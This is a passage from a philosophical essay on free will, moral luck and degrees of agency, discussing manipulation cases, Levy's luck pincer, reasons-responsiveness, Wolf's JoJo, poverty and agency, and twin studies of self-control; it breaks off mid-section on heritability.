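Critics can usually answer a soft-line reply by changing the example. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes a story of Mele's in which a goddess, Diana, creates a fertilised egg. She knows the state of the world and its laws, so she knows the egg will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie develops like anyone else, and nobody interferes with his thinking. Another story has no manipulator. Natalie is a gentle woman until a strange electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight, and the next day she calmly decides to kill her neighbour. If Natalie is blameless, it cannot be because someone else was using her.

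The best-known hard-line reply is McKenna's, who argues that Pereboom's argument can be run backwards. An open-minded person should start out undecided about whether the ordinary man in Case 4 is blameless, because the dispute is about whether determinism excuses people. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, they should end up undecided about Case 1 as well. McKenna adds that people sometimes change dramatically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts do, and nobody thinks they stop being responsible.

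Other compatibilists try to make the hard line easier to accept. John Martin Fischer suggests that Plum lacks autonomy in Case 1, but Fischer does not think responsibility requires autonomy. Montminy and Tinney hold that Plum deserves less blame there than an ordinary murderer, because the manipulation made it harder for him to do the right thing.

It is also unclear whether determinism explains why manipulated people seem blameless. De Marco and Cyr discuss a gentle woman, Paru, whose manipulators give her a killer's values but do not determine what she does next. She might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out. She kills the first, and many people would still not blame her. This judgement is awkward for libertarians, because Paru has the open future they ask for, but sceptics about responsibility can welcome it. However, De Marco and Cyr know of only one version in which the manipulation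 takes place before birth, as it does with Ernie. They say it is hard to construct such a case in which the person both meets the usual libertarian conditions and seems blameless.

McKenna's reply makes the argument much weaker for anyone still undecided about whether Plum is responsible, but being undecided gives them no reason to blame him. Compatibilists still face an uncomfortable choice between finding a difference among the four cases that holds up against every new example and blaming a man whose decision someone else caused by pressing a button.

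### How much depends on luck

Manipulation is a rare misfortune, and an imaginary one in Pereboom's examples. Luck affects everyone. Most people accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, which is that we can be judged morally only to the extent that what we are judged for depends on things we control. If a woman steps on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. Yet people constantly judge one another for things that depend partly on luck. Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds:

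| Kind of luck | What the person does not control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant | How things turn out | Two people shoot to kill, but one of the intended victims trips and the bullet misses |
| Circumstantial | The situations they face | A man collaborates with the Nazis, but might have led an exemplary life if his firm had sent him to Argentina in 1929 |
| Constitutive | Their character, temperament and abilities | A coward runs away instead of saving his child |
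| Causal | How earlier events determine what they do | Any act in a deterministic world |

Judging people for their intentions rather than the results of their actions does not keep luck out of blame, because their intentions depend on the situations they find themselves in. Judging them for what they would have done in other situations does not solve the problem, since that depends on their characters, which are also largely a matter of luck. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". He did not conclude that nobody is responsible. He thought we could neither give up the Control Principle nor live by it, and he left the problem as a paradox.

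Michael Zimmerman accepts much of this and still believes in blame. He holds that if two corrupt judges would both take a bribe, but only one is ever offered one, they are equally blameworthy. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, objects that this makes people guilty of far too much. A mild woman who would have organised a genocide in some remote circumstances would be as blameworthy as someone who had organised one. In Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck*, a woman learns from an angel that her husband, Charles, would have gambled away their savings if he had lost his job. He still has his job and thinks such gambling is wrong, so if she blamed him, he would have no idea what he was supposed to be sorry for.

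Hartman concludes that luck can make one person more blameworthy than another, while Neil Levy argues that luck leaves nobody blameworthy.

### Levy's luck pincer

Levy argues, in what he calls the luck pincer, that every morally significant act involves constitutive luck, present luck (luck at or around the time of the choice) or both, and that each of these kinds of luck removes responsibility. If Anna's character settled that she would steal, she was unlucky in her character. If her character didn't settle it, something else must have, such as a passing mood or her sister not happening to ring that evening. She might have worked on her character earlier, but the same two kinds of luck would have affected whether she decided to and whether she succeeded.

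Levy does not think that determinism threatens free will, so he is not a hard determinist. Gregg Caruso, who also defends the pincer, thinks that luck, determinism and indeterminism would each rule out the kind of free will that deserved blame requires.

Much depends on what counts as luck. Jesse Hill's *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?* sets out Levy's detailed definition before attacking it. On Levy's view, an event such as winning a lottery is lucky for someone if it matters to them, they have no direct control over it and it could easily have failed to happen. A trait can also be lucky, but the third condition is then that people differ considerably in whether they have it. A baby is unlucky to be born with a severe disability, but not lucky to be born cleverer than a dog, because nearly everyone is.

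Hill argues that many important acts are not lucky in either way. For example, Smith is walking to the shops when he finds a badly injured man. Nobody else is around, and Smith calls an ambulance on his phone. He directly controls whether he calls, and he could not easily have decided against it, since a morally competent person would almost always try to help. He acts on the sympathy and moral sense that most people have.

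Levy (2019) argues in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck* that the person in a case like this one deserves no praise if most people would have done the same, and was lucky after all if the act took unusual effort or an unusual disposition. Hill doesn't see why an act should deserve no praise merely because most people would have done it. The parallel claim about blame is even harder to accept. If most people in some town would have joined a lynch mob, it doesn't seem to follow that those who did are blameless.

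Hill also denies that luck always removes responsibility. In one of his examples, Ginny gives money to a charity after noticing an advertisement, and would not have given in thirty per cent of the ways things might easily have gone. Hill sees no reason to deny her all praise, since she gave because she wanted people to have clean water, though perhaps she deserves less than someone who would nearly always have given. He makes a similar point about Magnus Carlsen, who was born with an exceptional memory. Nobody is born a chess grandmaster, so Carlsen's best moves are only partly the result of luck.

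Caruso replies to such arguments with a principle of fairness. As Hill quotes it, people do not deserve praise or blame unless there is a "desert-entailing difference" between them, and Caruso holds that a difference due to luck is not one. But if two people differ only by luck, then at most it obviously follows that they deserve the same treatment. Zimmerman accepts this about the two judges and blames both. To conclude that neither deserves blame, Caruso needs the stronger claim that luck removes desert altogether, which Hill denies.

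### Whether luck is more than lack of control

Hartman thinks Levy's definition of luck is irrelevant to the puzzle about blame. Hartman accepts that luck in the everyday sense is more than lack of control, since the sunrise is outside our control and matters to us, but nobody would call it lucky. But the puzzle arises because people seem responsible for things they do not fully control, and it would remain even without a good theory of luck.

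Levy replies with a story about reckless drivers. Frog speeds round a blind corner and hits Badger, while Toad drives just as badly and hits nobody. Newt speeds down a high street crowded with people watching a parade and hits Hedgehog. None of the three fully controls what happens. Yet Frog was unlucky to hit someone and Newt was not, because anyone who drives like that through a crowd will probably injure somebody. Levy concludes that an outcome is a matter of luck only if it could easily have been different. A review of Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to Hartman on different grounds, arguing that the idea of lacking control depends on probability or on what could easily have happened, both of which Hartman rejects as accounts of luck for this purpose.

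Levy is right about how people use the word "luck", but this does not help the pincer much. Hartman's example is Jane, who grew up in a family of thieves, is happy to be a thief and steals a wallet. Levy agrees that she has direct control over what she does, but says that she is not responsible because she was unlucky in the upbringing that settled how she would act. So luck must remove responsibility directly, even when the person keeps control. Levy admits that he can only point to clear cases and common intuitions to explain why it would. He adds that nobody can say much more about why lack of control removes responsibility.

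Hill therefore thinks the argument from luck adds little of its own. On Levy's definition of luck, some acts are not lucky, and people can deserve some credit or blame for many that are. If luck just means that the causes of an act lie outside a person's control, then everyone is subject to it, but this only restates the traditional problem of free will. Hill does not claim to have shown that anyone is responsible, since he leaves open whether determinism, or something else unrelated to luck, rules responsibility out.

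### Kane's undetermined choices

Robert Kane, a libertarian, agrees with the sceptics that moral responsibility requires ultimate control, and tries to show that people could have it without any miracle. He concentrates on moments when a person is torn. Suppose Anna is trying both to resist the money and to take it. Kane suggests that this conflict creates chaotic activity in her brain, which magnifies tiny undetermined events so that either effort might succeed. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she recognises as her own. Kane calls such choices self-forming. They help to shape her character, so she can also be responsible for later acts that come from it without a struggle.

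If Kane is right, the regress stops at these choices. Strawson reads him as accepting that people must make themselves to be responsible. Hartman disputes this reading because Kane does not think every free act must get its freedom from an earlier one.

Strawson asks how an undetermined outcome could help make Anna responsible for her character. If her effort to be honest succeeds and improves her character, she seems merely to have been lucky. Waller makes the same objection by giving Betty a double, Barbara. Both have grown up in a racist society, have exactly the same abilities and character, and are struggling equally hard over whether to give up their racist beliefs. A particle moves one way in Betty's brain and another way in Barbara's, and Betty rejects racism while Barbara clings to it. Each made a choice she was trying to make, but neither controlled what made their choices different.

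Kane answers that chance does not always excuse people. A man who tries to smash a glass table is to blame if it breaks, even if it was undetermined whether it would, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. This is a good reason to think that Barbara's choice is her own. It does less to explain why she deserves blame and Betty does not, because the man was not also trying equally hard to leave the table alone.

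Levy would say that a person is responsible for doing one thing rather than another only if luck does not explain the difference. One objection, which Hill takes from a review by J. Garrett, is that a man who gives a dollar to somebody in a crowded street can be responsible for giving it even if he has no idea why he chose that person. But he would have given money away whoever he chose, whereas people would blame Anna for choosing theft over honesty.

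Other libertarians believe that people can cause their own decisions without anything causing them to do so. Waller regards this as an appeal to miracles. Pereboom grants that such a power might give people the control that blame requires, but he thinks it does not fit with what we know from physics.

### Resentment without foundations

All these arguments assume that blame needs a justification that the facts about human action might fail to provide. Galen Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, questioned this assumption in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He began with the feelings people have towards those they deal with, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt. He called these reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will others show us. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent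 him only in the second case.

P. F. Strawson then looked at when people give up resentment. Sometimes they learn that the person who hurt them meant no harm, because he slipped or did not know what he was doing. At other times they decide that they cannot have an ordinary relationship with him, perhaps because he is a small child or severely deranged. They then see him as someone to manage, treat or train, which P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude. Determinism would not give us either reason to stop resenting everyone, because it does not imply that nobody ever acts out of ill will, and it cannot imply that everybody is abnormal.

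He also doubted that people could give up these attitudes altogether, since almost all human relationships involve them. If we could choose, he thought it would be rational to decide by asking what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would not settle that question. On this view, Anna's employer has good reason to resent her because he trusted her with the cash box and she took advantage of him, and he does not need to find out whether she created her own character.

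A hard determinist can agree that resentment is natural and that it responds to something real. But Nagel's worry arises within the practice that P. F. Strawson describes. People excuse someone who was pushed because that person had no control over what happened, and the sceptic asks why the same reasoning should not apply to a person's character and its causes. P. F. Strawson can reply that being pushed excuses someone because it shows that they meant no harm, and that a bad character does not show this. This disagreement is much like the one about JoJo, since two explanations of an excuse fit the familiar cases equally well.

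People's inability to stop blaming one another also does little to show that anyone deserves blame. Galen Strawson admits that his own argument has little effect on how free people feel. Someone who stops outside a shop with their last ten pounds, and has to choose between buying a cake and giving the money to Oxfam, will feel entirely responsible for the choice even if they accept every step of the argument. He thinks this feeling shows how deeply people believe they are responsible, but that it gives no reason to think the belief is true.

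Pereboom also denies that we must either resent people or manage them as if they were ill. He thinks that sadness and disappointment at what someone has done can replace resentment, and that people can be glad of a kindness, and show it, without thinking that the other person deserves praise. Anna's employer could tell her that he feels let down, ask her to explain herself and expect her to return the money, without believing that she deserves to suffer. P. F. Strawson would have doubted that people could live like this for long. But even if Strawson was right, the employer may need a better reason than his resentment to harm her.

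## What it means to have more or less agency

The arguments against blame apply equally to Anna and Mark, but the comparative claim is that Anna had more practical agency than Mark when each was alone with the cash box. A determinist may find this puzzling, because both thefts followed from the distant past and the laws of nature, and neither can have followed more strictly than the other.

Differences in responsibility are hard to explain for anyone who thinks that freedom means exemption from natural causes. Kant held that every human action is either entirely free or entirely determined by natural necessity. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues that he therefore cannot adequately explain why some people are more responsible than others. But people can differ in how much control they have without any of them being exempt from causes.

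If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature determine what a thermostat, a four-year-old and her mother each do in a cold kitchen. They still differ in how many facts would have changed their behaviour if those facts had been different. The thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature drops below eighteen degrees, even if the house is empty or the boiler is leaking. The child can respond to more than the temperature. She will put on a jumper if her mother asks her to, but a gas bill due in six weeks has no influence on her. Her mother can take account of the cold, the child, the boiler and the bill.

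People can differ in how much control they have even if no one is the ultimate source of their own character. A hard determinist can therefore agree that the mother has more control than the child, and that some adults have more than others.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The best-known account of this sort of control is Fischer and Ravizza's, which *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) explains and extends. Fischer and Ravizza look at the process that produced an act, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would have responded to other reasons. They require the process to have what they call receptivity and reactivity.

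Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, including moral ones. The reasons a person recognises must form a pattern that an outsider who knew the person's beliefs and values could understand. Suppose Eric thinks $1,000 is too much to pay for a Super Bowl ticket but sees nothing wrong with paying $1,001 or $5,000. He has got one case right without grasping why the price matters.

Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Here Fischer and Ravizza ask for much less. The same process need only lead the person, in at least one possible situation, to act on a good enough reason to do something else. Michael McKenna thinks one such situation is too few. But the standard has to be fairly low, because people often recognise what they ought to do and don't do it, and most of us would not excuse all of them.

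Anna and Mark probably both meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for responsibility. Each clerk knew that taking the money was theft, and each would have left it alone if the manager had been standing in the doorway. Fischer and Ravizza think blameworthiness can vary, but they treat responsibility as something a person either has or lacks. We would therefore have to add something to their theory to distinguish between the two clerks.

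### Marcia and Thomas

Coates and Swenson add the idea that agency comes in degrees. In their main example, Marcia promises to collect you from the airport and doesn't turn up. When you complain, she tells you that she has been depressed, couldn't get off the couch that day, and has been letting all her friends down. On a later trip, Thomas makes the same promise and breaks it. He says he knew he ought to come, but one of his favourite films was on television.

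Thomas seems more to blame than Marcia, although both recognised the reason to go and both are reactive enough to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. Either would have left home if the building had caught fire, or if a reliable caller had offered them a million dollars to go out for an hour.

Coates and Swenson explain the difference using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. One world is near another if the differences between them are few or trivial. In the nearest world in which Thomas keeps his promise, he feels slightly less lazy or there is something duller on television. The nearest world in which Marcia gets off the couch is much further away, perhaps one in which there is a fire. The further away such a world is, the less reactive and responsible the person is.

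This also helps make sense of the natural thought that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia. For Coates and Swenson, it means that more would have had to be different for her to keep it. They don't think it means that stronger causes were pushing her, since the causes acting on Thomas may have been just as strong.

Marcia's trouble is mostly with reactivity. Coates and Swenson support this with the writer Andrew Solomon's account of his own depression. He could not get himself to the shower, and he wept because his inability seemed so idiotic. It would probably not have seemed idiotic to him if he had seen no reason to wash. But they accept that depression usually weakens receptivity too, so that a depressed person may no longer see a sunny day as a reason to go for a walk.

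Coates and Swenson's measure does not depend on whether van Inwagen or Lewis is right about the ability to act otherwise in a deterministic world. On either view, the same amount would have had to be different for Marcia to drive to the airport, and Coates and Swenson say that nothing in their account presupposes compatibilism. A hard determinist can use the same distances to compare how much agency people have without drawing any conclusion about blame.

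Receptivity varies too. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Noticing a security camera would have deterred either of them, so they are about equally reactive in that respect. But a 14-year-old usually understands less well why robbery is wrong and applies that understanding less consistently. Coates and Swenson conclude that Alexandra is less responsible than Davis. They add that teenagers tend to have trouble with impulse control, which is a problem of reactivity.

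A person can also be less receptive to reasons in one area but normally receptive elsewhere. Jared, for example, seems uncouth because he grew up in a home where nobody cared much about manners. He misses reasons of etiquette that other people notice at once, but he is no worse at noticing other kinds of reasons. Though trivial, his case shows how an unchosen upbringing can reduce one part of a person's agency without making them less capable in general.

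Someone can also damage their own receptivity to reasons. Coates and Swenson imagine a racist who has repeatedly chosen to dwell on hateful thoughts, until he can hardly see why he should treat people of other races as equals. They hold him responsible for this, so his poor receptivity does little to excuse him. This affects how much we can blame him, but not how much agency he has now. His ability to recognise these reasons is just as poor as it would be if his parents had taught him to think that way.

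### Putting a number on it

Distance by itself can mislead. Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, points out that if someone simply loves cake, the worlds in which they turn down a slice are far away, but this doesn't make them any less able to turn it down. He therefore suggests that a view like Coates and Swenson's should use a ratio:

degree of freedom of action = (distance to the nearest world in which the person chooses otherwise) ÷ (distance to the nearest world in which the person chooses otherwise *and does so*)

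The second distance can never be smaller than the first, because every world in which someone chooses otherwise and does so is also a world in which they choose otherwise. The ratio is 1 if the person would have acted otherwise on choosing to. It falls towards 0 as one has to go further to find a world in which they carry out the choice. (Kaiserman's own footnote words the fraction the other way up, but the limits he gives, 1 and 0, require this order.)

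This example applies it to the broken promises, using invented distances and a third friend, Priya, who loves the film that Thomas only likes.

| Friend | Nearest world in which they decide to go | Nearest world in which they decide to go and do go | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Priya | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Marcia | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |

It would take a lot to make Priya decide to miss the film, but if she decided to, she would. Measured by distance alone, she would look almost as unfree as Marcia. The ratio groups her with Thomas, which seems right because nothing prevents her from acting on her decisions.

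If Marcia finds it hard to decide to drive to the airport but would go as soon as she had decided, her score is also 1, so the ratio doesn't measure her difficulty. Kaiserman suggests a parallel ratio for free will, which compares the nearest world in which she wants to choose otherwise with the nearest in which she wants to and does. Even this simple proposal therefore gives each person two scores, and someone can do well on one and badly on the other.

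Kaiserman notes that a measure might count worlds rather than measure their distance, using the share of the nearest relevant worlds in which the person succeeds. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a gambler decides to go home in ten equally near worlds and actually leaves in three of them. His distance ratio is 1, because the nearest world in which he decides to leave and does so is no further away than the nearest in which he decides to leave. His success rate is only 0.3, which probably better matches how his family would describe him.

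All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has a unit for the distance between possible worlds. Coates and Swenson say that people have to judge nearness as a whole and cannot calculate it by counting the facts two worlds share. Their account explains well why one person has more control than another in a clear case such as Marcia's, but it would help much less in deciding whether a tired parent has more control than an anxious student.

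### Looking at what actually caused the act

Kaiserman doesn't think any measure of this kind can succeed, because all of them depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. In one of his examples, Alan is on a diet but eats a slice of cake. Unknown to him, Becky has poisoned it. She very nearly told him just beforehand, and if she had, he would have left it alone. Her near-confession brings a world in which Alan refuses the cake much nearer, but it can't make him any more responsible for breaking his diet. The ratio gives the right result in this case as long as Alan would have left the cake if he had decided to, because both distances then shrink together.

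The next example is also a problem for the ratio. A neuroscientist monitors Alan's brain and will make him choose the cake if he starts to want badly to refuse it. He never starts to want this, so she does nothing. Like Black in Frankfurt's story, she makes no difference to why Alan acts. But because of her, there is no longer a nearby world in which he wants to refuse the cake and succeeds, so his score for free will drops sharply.

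Coates and Swenson would answer such cases by comparing only the chains of causes that lead to the act and ignoring bystanders who play no part in them. Kaiserman then changes the case so that the obstacle is inside Alan, who has a serious compulsion that would take over if he badly wanted to refuse the cake. The compulsion stays dormant, and he eats for his own reasons, just as anyone else might. Kaiserman thinks Alan is fully responsible. Coates and Swenson could presumably ignore the dormant compulsion too, but responsibility in their theory would then depend mostly on the actual causes of the act, as Kaiserman thinks it should.

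His own view is that a person is responsible for an act to the extent that reasons caused it. Several causes can contribute to one act in different amounts. The causes that count are the person's reasons for acting and the absence of reasons against it. Suppose Alan and Betty both eat cake because they want some. Alan would have stopped if he had learned that it was poisoned, but Betty would have carried on, because her thinking about food is cut off from everything else she cares about. The absence of poison therefore helped cause Alan's act but not Betty's, so Alan is more responsible.

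Many people with addictions fall somewhere in the middle. If a craving contributed sixty per cent to someone's taking a drug and reasons contributed forty (these figures are also invented), that person would be partly responsible. Credit works the same way. A child who resists one marshmallow now to get two later may succeed only because it is the right time of day and nothing is distracting her. She did what she had most reason to do, but she deserves only some of the credit because her reasons were only part of the cause.

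Kaiserman also says that no kind of cause excuses people in itself. Poverty, for example, excuses someone only if it left reasons with less influence on the act. If Mark took the money because the rent was due and nobody would lend it to him, he acted for reasons, so on Kaiserman's account he may be no less responsible than Anna, even though he had fewer ways of paying the rent.

The account has its own difficulties. Kaiserman accepts that it is crucial whether something like the time of day is a cause of the child's success or only a background condition, but leaves the question to other work. It is also hard to say why the absence of poison caused Alan's act and not Betty's without mentioning what each would have done if the cake had been poisoned. Kaiserman allows that facts about causes may depend on facts about other possibilities, so the two approaches may be closer than they appear.

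They also seem to answer different questions. Kaiserman's examples show that an obstacle which never came into play doesn't make someone less responsible for a particular act. But Alan's dormant compulsion would matter a great deal if we wanted to know whether he could keep to a diet. Practical agency concerns what people can do over months and years, so it makes sense to ask how they would respond if their circumstances changed.

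### JoJo and the reasons an upbringing can hide

Everyone in these examples recognises the reason they fail to act on, or at least could fairly easily be brought to see it. JoJo, the dictator's son in Wolf (1987), *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, apparently could not. He spends his boyhood at his father's side and shares his father's cruel values, and as an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers emphatically that he does.

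Wolf was criticising philosophers who hold, roughly, that people are responsible when their acts express desires or values that they accept on reflection. JoJo meets this condition as well as anyone could. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She thinks he lacks sanity, which she defines as the ability to recognise the world for what it is, including what is right and wrong. She doesn't conclude that he needed to create himself to be responsible.

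*Wolf on Freedom*, a teaching handout by Sider, points out an asymmetry in this view. A good upbringing may shape a child just as thoroughly as JoJo's did, and the child has no more choice about it, but only the bad upbringing takes freedom away. This will seem arbitrary to sceptics such as Galen Strawson, who think what matters is whether people chose their influences. But we should expect the asymmetry if the question is how much agency people have, because some unchosen influences teach children to recognise reasons and others prevent them from learning to.

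In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) tested whether other people share Wolf's judgement. They gave students at Bowling Green State University one of three stories about JoJo (thirty students per story) and asked how blameworthy he was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| What the story told students about JoJo | Average blame |
|---|---|
| He is a cruel dictator, with no mention of his upbringing | 5.8 |
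| He grew up as the son of a cruel dictator, cut off from the outside world | 4.77 |
| The same, but at 21 he spent a year in a country whose leaders respect their people | 4.93 |

The upbringing lowered the average by about a point, and the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant. But none of the students who read the second story, which is close to Wolf's own, thought JoJo was entirely blameless. The year abroad made almost no difference, which surprised Faraci and Shoemaker. They suggest that students saw JoJo's ignorance as too deep for a year's exposure to correct, but still thought he should have known better. In their view, blame should vary with how hard it was for him to recognise that what he did was wrong.

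With only thirty students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the year abroad, as Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge. Its results are also about how people blame, so they can't establish what JoJo was able to see. Faraci and Shoemaker do make a good objection to Wolf on this point. JoJo doesn't know that cruelty is wrong, but it doesn't follow that he is unable to know it. To measure his agency, we would need to know how much it would take to make him see that cruelty is wrong, and we can't learn that from the story.

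Less extreme societies can also keep people from recognizing moral reasons. In *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) argues that the capacity to respond to moral reasons is a set of skills that people acquire from those around them. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, many men saw unwanted advances at work as harmless flirting, and even the women who suffered them found it hard to say what was wrong. All the relevant facts were visible, but people had not learned to see them as evidence of a serious wrong. On Rudy-Hiller's view, society helps determine which moral reasons people can recognize, as well as how easily they can use a moral capacity they already have.

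Rudy-Hiller also uses Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on the culture of honour in the American South. In their experiments, someone bumped into students in a corridor and insulted them. Southern students reacted more angrily than northern ones, behaved more aggressively afterwards, and had higher levels of hormones associated with stress and aggression. They seem to have learned to treat an insult as a threat to their reputation that needed an answer. This suggests that upbringing affects reactivity as well as receptivity, though it doesn't show that any southern student was unable to walk away.

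Vargas (2018), in *The Social Constitution of Agency and Responsibility*, takes a similar view of people who live under oppression. He argues that their culpability depends both on what they are like and on the circumstances that shape their agency, so oppression affects it in some cases and not in others. He thinks it callous to say that oppression never affects how culpable people are, and disrespectful to say that it always excuses them. On this view, we can't find out how much agency people have by studying them in isolation.

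### Capacities, options and confidence

So far agency has mostly meant inner capacities, but it also depends on outer options and on confidence that planning will pay off. Mark may have understood as well as Anna why he shouldn't steal, and still have been worse placed to avoid it because he had no sister with money to lend. He may also have doubted that any plan he made would work. A prior advantage can supply any of the three, and they need separate treatment because a person can have one without the others.

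In *Poverty, Responsibility Practices, and Social Welfare*, Meyers describes autonomy as a collection of skills that people have to different degrees. These skills include understanding one's own feelings, getting useful advice from others, learning from memory, imagining alternatives, reasoning about them, recovering from setbacks and sticking to a decision. Someone may easily imagine another life but struggle to stick to the decision to pursue it. Meyers insists that nearly all adults, including poor and oppressed ones, have enough of these skills to deserve respect for their choices. She describes the agency of people who live under oppression as robust but burdened by unjust conditions.

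Options are what people can do with such skills. *Trapped in the Present* (Morton, 2024) illustrates their importance with Radu, a homeless man in Bucharest whom Bruce O'Neill interviewed. Radu is too old for manual labour and has too little education for other jobs. He has plenty of time to think while he queues for food, but his thinking cannot lead to anything. He told O'Neill he was bored with life and no longer had desires. Morton says he lacks scaffolds, by which she means institutions such as schools and workplaces that offer people a path they can plan to follow. More willpower would help him little without them.

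Confidence depends largely on whether a person's circumstances are stable enough for plans to work. A factory worker in Kalofer, Bulgaria, whom Morton quotes from a World Bank study, was working three days a week and never knew whether the plant would close. Workers in rich countries can face similar uncertainty. If rain is likely to keep customers away from a coffee shop, scheduling software may recommend cutting a worker's shift at short notice. She will then find it hard to arrange childcare or enrol on a course, however good she is at planning.

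This kind of confidence is different from self-efficacy, which is a person's confidence in their ability to do what they set out to do. The factory worker might have had plenty of self-efficacy and still have been right not to plan. Someone else might have a secure job and a supportive family but give up on every plan because they are convinced they will fail. Encouragement might help that person, but the factory worker needs a more reliable employer.

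Morton uses these points to argue that being poor is essentially being in a situation that systematically undermines a reasonable person's ability to pursue long-term aims. She specifies a "reasonable person" because an exceptional individual can succeed almost anywhere. A writer may manage a page in a noisy coffee shop with her four-year-old tugging at her shirt, but this doesn't make it a good place to write. Similarly, the fact that a few people plan their way out of poverty doesn't show that poverty leaves people free to plan.

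The account implies that the way a welfare benefit is provided can affect how poor a family is. In one school district, every child gets a free lunch. In another, poor families get the same lunch, but they have to prove that they qualify and may lose it if their income rises briefly. Morton says that the families in the first district are less poor, even if the children eat exactly the same food, because they can count on the lunch and have one less thing to worry about. Whether such worries also affect how well people think is a question for psychologists, but the families in the first district can rely on more either way.

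Ci (2012), in *Agency and Other Stakes of Poverty*, distinguishes three kinds of poverty by what a shortage of money can threaten. People in subsistence poverty can't meet their physical needs. People in status poverty are at the bottom of a society in which money brings respect. People in agency poverty lack the resources for the activities through which members of their society become, and see themselves as, people who can act effectively in the world. An ascetic who chooses to live on very little may be as hungry as someone who is poor against his will, but he keeps his agency and self-respect because his hunger is part of a life he wants.

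Ci thinks the resources people need for agency depend on what their society expects of them. If employers expect a level of cleanliness that requires a shower and a washing machine, someone without them has less agency than they would in a society without that expectation. Ci therefore argues that agency poverty can grow while people become better fed, and thinks this happened in China after Mao, when wealth again became a condition of respect.

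One objection to this comparison is that a person in Mao's China might have had everything needed for the approved way of life and still have had very few ways to live. Ci himself says that Mao's China valued and allowed only one kind of self, the ascetic communist, and he acknowledges the disaster of the Great Leap Forward. His standard helps identify who falls below what their own society treats as normal, but it is less useful for measuring how many options anyone in that society has. A measure of practical agency has to include both.

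### Why there is no single ranking

Capacities, options and confidence don't always go together. Nadia grew up in a loving and orderly home and trained as an engineer. She weighs her choices carefully and keeps to what she decides. But she then fled a war to a country that doesn't recognise her qualifications, and she now works in a warehouse where her shifts change every week. She has strong capacities but few options and little reason to trust that a plan will work. Oliver lives on a trust fund and could move to another city or start a degree next month. He has dropped out of four degrees, each within weeks, but nothing bad has ever come of it, so he is sure that a fifth would go well.

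If one asks who would stick to a difficult decision, Nadia has more agency. If one asks who could be living a different life by next summer, it is probably Oliver. To say who has more overall, one would have to decide how much each kind of advantage counts. Give them invented scores out of ten:

| | Capacities | Options | Confidence | Total, counted equally | Total, with capacities counted three times |
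|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 32 |
| Oliver | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 | 26 |

Oliver has more agency by the first total and Nadia has more by the second. Which total is right depends on why someone is comparing them, not on any fact about either person. A friend choosing a partner for a risky climb would care most about Nadia's steadiness, whereas someone studying the effects of inherited wealth would care about Oliver's options.

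Morton considers objections that raise a similar difficulty for her account. A pensioner on a tiny income may have an entirely predictable future, and a very rich person may have no time to think beyond today's crisis. She replies that the pensioner has few options beyond meeting his immediate needs, whereas the rich person can pay others to plan or rearrange his life to leave more time for it. This explains why the pensioner is poor and the rich person isn't, but only by considering several kinds of advantage together, and she accepts that there are degrees.

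Some people's agency can be compared even without a single ranking. If one person has at least as much of every kind of advantage as another, and more of some, then that person has more agency however one weighs the advantages. Anna had more agency than Mark in this way, because she had the advantage in capacities, options and confidence. Many real pairs are more like Nadia and Oliver, and the claim that one of them simply has more agency than the other may be neither true nor false until someone specifies what to compare.

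## How far early advantages shape self-control and planning

Anna was better than Mark at making plans and keeping to them, and a childhood with savings and steady routines may have helped. But if people from better homes have more self-control, the homes may not be the only cause. Parents also pass on genes, which may affect both the home they provide and their child's self-control. A calm child may also get calmer care because she is easy to look after.

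A correlation is not enough to establish the comparative claim, which says that unearned advantages affect the capacities people use in choosing. Experiments are the best test because researchers assign the advantage at random, so the children who receive it differ beforehand from those who don't only by chance. Such experiments are rare, so much of the evidence comes from twins and from studies that follow children for decades.

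Most of this research is about self-control, roughly the capacity to override an impulse in order to meet a standard or reach a goal. Some is about executive function, a group of mental skills that includes keeping information in mind (working memory) and holding back an automatic response (inhibitory control). Planning depends on all of these, but few studies measure it directly.

### What twins show about genes

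*The heritability of self-control* (Willems, Boesen and colleagues, 2019) combined 31 twin studies covering 33,276 twins. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share practically all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason.

The self-control scores of identical twins correlated at 0.58, and those of fraternal twins at 0.28. The gap between these figures reflects only half of the genetic effect, because fraternal twins already share the other half. A standard formula therefore doubles it to estimate heritability, which is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences:

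heritability = 2 × (0.58 − 0.28) = 0.60

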